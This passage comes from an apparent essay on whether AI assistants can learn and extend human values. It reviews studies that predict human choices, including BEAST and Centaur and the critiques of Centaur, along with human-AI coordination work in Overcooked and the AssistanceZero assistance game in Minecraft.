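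A separate, less noticed track of the 2018 competition is more relevant to an assistant with a single user, because competitors had to predict individuals' choices. They knew how each of 30 people had chosen in 25 problems, and had to predict the same person's choices in five more. None of the 12 entries beat the organisers' simple baseline, which predicted that each person would choose as the average person did in that problem.

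So knowing someone's choices on 25 problems added nothing useful to knowing what other people had chosen. The baseline could draw on the choices of at least 90 other people for each of the five problems, an advantage that an assistant will often lack. People may also differ more over honesty than over small gambles, in which case their individual choices would matter more. But the result is a reason to doubt that a person's values can be learned from her own choices alone, even with a good model of choice.

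### Gambles described in words

People rarely get their options as a list of payoffs and probabilities. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) had a language model describe 1,000 pairs of gambles in words, without giving the numbers. In one pair, A paid 1 for certain, and B paid 5 with a 23% chance and 2 otherwise. B always pays more, but the model described A as an option that "may seem appealing for its consistency" and B as one for risk-takers, so a sensible person reading the descriptions could choose either.

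About 31 people chose between each pair, with real money at stake. The researchers trained models on 900 pairs and tested them on the other 100:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on worded and numerical gambles | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on worded gambles | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on worded gambles and gambles labelled by BEAST | 0.0123 |
| Language model asked to choose, without fine-tuning | 0.0170 |
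| Language model given personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
| Regression on BEAST-style features taken from the text | 0.0395 |

Using BEAST either made the predictions worse or failed to improve them. The method that relied on it most had a typical error of about 20 percentage points, against about 10 for the best fine-tuned model. On gambles given as numbers, however, BEAST-GB did better than a fine-tuned GPT-4o, with an error of 0.0094 against 0.0104.

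Marantz and Plonsky are cautious about the cause. BEAST needs numbers, so they had a language model make judgements from the text, such as which gamble had the better worst case. The problem may lie in this translation rather than in the theory. With 100 test pairs, the small differences at the top of the table mean little, but the large difference matters for values because a user's rules and requests mostly come in words. A formal model that takes payoffs as inputs can't use a rule like "don't bother my family at weekends" until something turns it into quantities, and in this study that step lost a lot of information.

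The worded gambles also complicate the lesson about data size. BEAST gave no advantage here with nine hundred problems, although it had given Bourgin and colleagues' network a large advantage with close to that number. GPT-4o had already been trained on a great deal of human text, which seems to have provided what BEAST gave a network with no earlier training.

### A language model trained on psychology experiments

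Centaur is an attempt to replace separate theories of choice with one learned model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. Fine-tuning increased the number of weights in the model by 0.15%.

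They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, including one based on prospect theory. The score is the average of −log p for the choice each person made, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Task-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
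| Task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A model that always gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% would score 0.44, and one that always gave it about 57% would score 0.56. On familiar experiments, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one case.

The other rows concern new situations. The new story replaced spaceships in search of treasure with magic carpets but kept the task the same. In the three-option task, people learned by trial and error which option paid best. The specialised model did little better there than random guessing, which would score 1.10. The researchers had left all logical reasoning experiments out of the training data, and no specialised model was available for comparison. Centaur also predicted choices well in six other kinds of experiment, including one about moral decisions. A smaller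 version with 8 billion weights did well on experiments similar to its training data but was less reliable on those that differed more.

These are impressive results for learning without an explicit theory, but Centaur had advantages in the three-option comparison. Binz and colleagues set the specialised model's parameters using a two-option task, then applied the model to three options. Centaur's training data had no three-option experiments either, but it did include some with more than three options. Centaur can also adapt to each participant by reading their earlier choices, whereas each specialised model used one set of parameters for everyone. Psychologists normally fit such models to each participant.

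### Critics of Centaur

A model can predict each of a person's choices well without behaving like a person when it chooses on its own. For example, someone might choose repeatedly between two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap after 50 goes. She notices after a few losses and switches. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right on nearly every go, because she rarely switches. But if it has to play by itself, it will stay with the first machine indefinitely.

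*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested Centaur on this task. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's own play looked more like the learner's. The learner was a standard psychological model, not a group of people, so this part of the test is stronger evidence of a gap between Centaur's predictions and its own play than of a failure to resemble humans.

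Their next test did use human data, from the "horizon task", in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often it chose the better option as the remaining choices ran down, and found that it did not follow the human pattern. Both findings can be right, since a model can match human averages without making its choices in the way people do.

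The last test was a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data. People have to work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and then notice when the rule changes. A model designed for the task predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and its own behaviour was closer to theirs. After the rule changed, Centaur kept applying the old one much more often than people do. This is a weakness for generalising human values, because a system might have to recognise when a person's usual rule no longer applies.

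This time the comparison favoured the specialised model, because researchers fit such a model to data from the task it is designed for, while Centaur had never seen card sorting. Together, the two papers suggest that specialised models do well on tasks they have been built for and fitted to, and that Centaur does better on tasks that have no such model. That gives Centaur an advantage in new situations, though its card sorting results show that it can't replace a good model of the task.

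Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects to the whole approach, arguing that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition", which predicts what people do without explaining how they think. One reply is that such predictions can still be useful. Namazova and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, although they think Centaur does not yet meet that standard.

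Binz and colleagues' answer is to use Centaur to find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated them positively. The researchers asked another language model to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Written as a formula, this explanation fitted the choices better than the original study's theories, scoring 181.7 on a measure where lower is better. But Centaur scored 72.5, so the formula left out something that helps predict people's choices.

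The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had not. In all of them, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules brought the score to 71.7, as good as Centaur's, and kept the formula readable. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a large network from scratch. Using Centaur to improve the formula reverses BEAST's role in the earlier hybrids, where the theory supplied the starting point and the data corrected it.

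### Acting with a partner

An assistant needs to make good predictions, but it also has to choose its own actions. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Micah Carroll and colleagues studied whether agents need a model of people to work with them. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points by making and serving soup.

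The usual alternative is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. This works well in a competitive two-player game such as chess, where an opponent who plays strangely usually plays worse. In a cooperative game, however, an agent can come to rely on its copy's habits. If both copies always go round the kitchen clockwise, the agent and a person who goes the other way will keep blocking each other.

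Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing a cooking game in pairs, trained a network to imitate them, and then trained an agent to play well with the imitation. When paired with real people, this agent generally scored higher than agents trained without the human model. However, the human model only copied behaviour, without separating what people wanted from their mistakes. It was also trained on games in the same kitchens that the researchers used for testing.

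Two years later, DJ Strouse and colleagues got better results without any human data (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, 2021). They trained many self-play agents from different random starting points and saved a copy of each at the beginning, middle and end of training. The copies had different habits and levels of skill, and some were very poor players. An agent that learned to work with all of them scored higher with real people than self-play agents or an agent trained with a model that imitated people. The human participants also preferred it.

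This is probably the clearest win for general training methods in any of these comparisons. Varied training removes habits that only work in training, which is also why moving the coin helped in CoinRun. But all the partners in Overcooked shared the goal of making soup and differed only in how they pursued it, and the game scored every partnership correctly. Strouse and colleagues could therefore generate all the variety they needed without learning anything about what people want.

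### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

In *AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) set up an assistance game in Minecraft, where an assistant helps a person build a house without being told what house she has in mind. The assistant can see only what she builds. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, so it can't consider them one by one.

Their method extends AlphaZero, which learned board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. In AssistanceZero, the network also predicts what the person will do next and which actions will serve her goal. The assistant uses both predictions to search for helpful actions while it is still unclear what she is building. As with the forged letter, taking that uncertainty into account can stop the assistant from acting on its most likely guess when a mistake would do too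 much harm.

AssistanceZero outperformed assistants trained to imitate and assistants trained by reinforcement learning without the search. In a study with real participants, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish their buildings. The comparison with imitation is the closest there is to a direct test of an assistance game against the method that language-model training starts with.

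It's less clear how much of the gain came from the human model. The assistants trained by ordinary reinforcement learning played the same assistance game and still did worse, so the search and the extra predictions must account for part of the improvement. The imitating assistants learned from recorded examples, without practising. A comparison that isolated the human model would give every assistant the same practice and search, and change only the model of the person.

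Training also depended on simulated people whose goals the programmers knew. Every possible goal is an arrangement of blocks, so a participant may want a house the assistant has never seen, but she can't want anything that the game doesn't allow. A new house is much less of a change than a bank account would be for an assistant that has only handled email. Each participant also knows what she is building, so the test doesn't cover unsettled preferences.

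### From predicting choices to extending values

An assistant that gets access to a bank account has no record of its user's verdicts on banking. It therefore has less data to learn from than even the 1% of choices13k with which BEAST helped most. That would seem to favour explicit models, but no one has a model of honesty comparable to BEAST. Erev and colleagues could build on decades of experiments with gambles, and most other psychological theories of the same choices did much worse. A weak theory of moral judgement would probably help as little as prospect theory did in the competitions, or do harm, as BEAST did with gambles described in words.

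Pretrained language models are the other source of knowledge when there are no examples, and the results on gambles described in words suggest that they are the better one for anything people express in words. They are known to predict more rational choices than people actually make, but fine-tuning on recorded choices can reduce this error. A sensible hybrid for values might therefore start from a language model, train it on human judgements, and add an explicit model only where there is good evidence about a particular human error, as with the noisy online workers. No one has tested such a hybrid on moral judgements outside its training data.

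A perfect score on such a test would not show that a model can distinguish what people want from their mistakes, because all the prediction studies count whatever a person chose as the right answer, even if it was a mistake. BEAST offers a way to separate the two, because one of its terms is the average payoff and the rest describe how people stray from it. A system could use the average payoff as an estimate of what the person wants. But this works only because researchers assume that people in these experiments want more money, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour can supply that kind of assumption.

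A test of value generalisation would need to score models against people's considered verdicts. Researchers could record people's quick verdicts on familiar cases, then give the same people unlimited time to think about unfamiliar ones, with the chance to hear objections and change their minds. A model that had seen only the quick verdicts would have to predict the considered ones. Both Centaur's successors and hybrids like BEAST-GB could be tested this way. The considered verdicts would still depend on how the researchers chose the objections, but a model that only copied hasty approvals would no longer get a perfect score.
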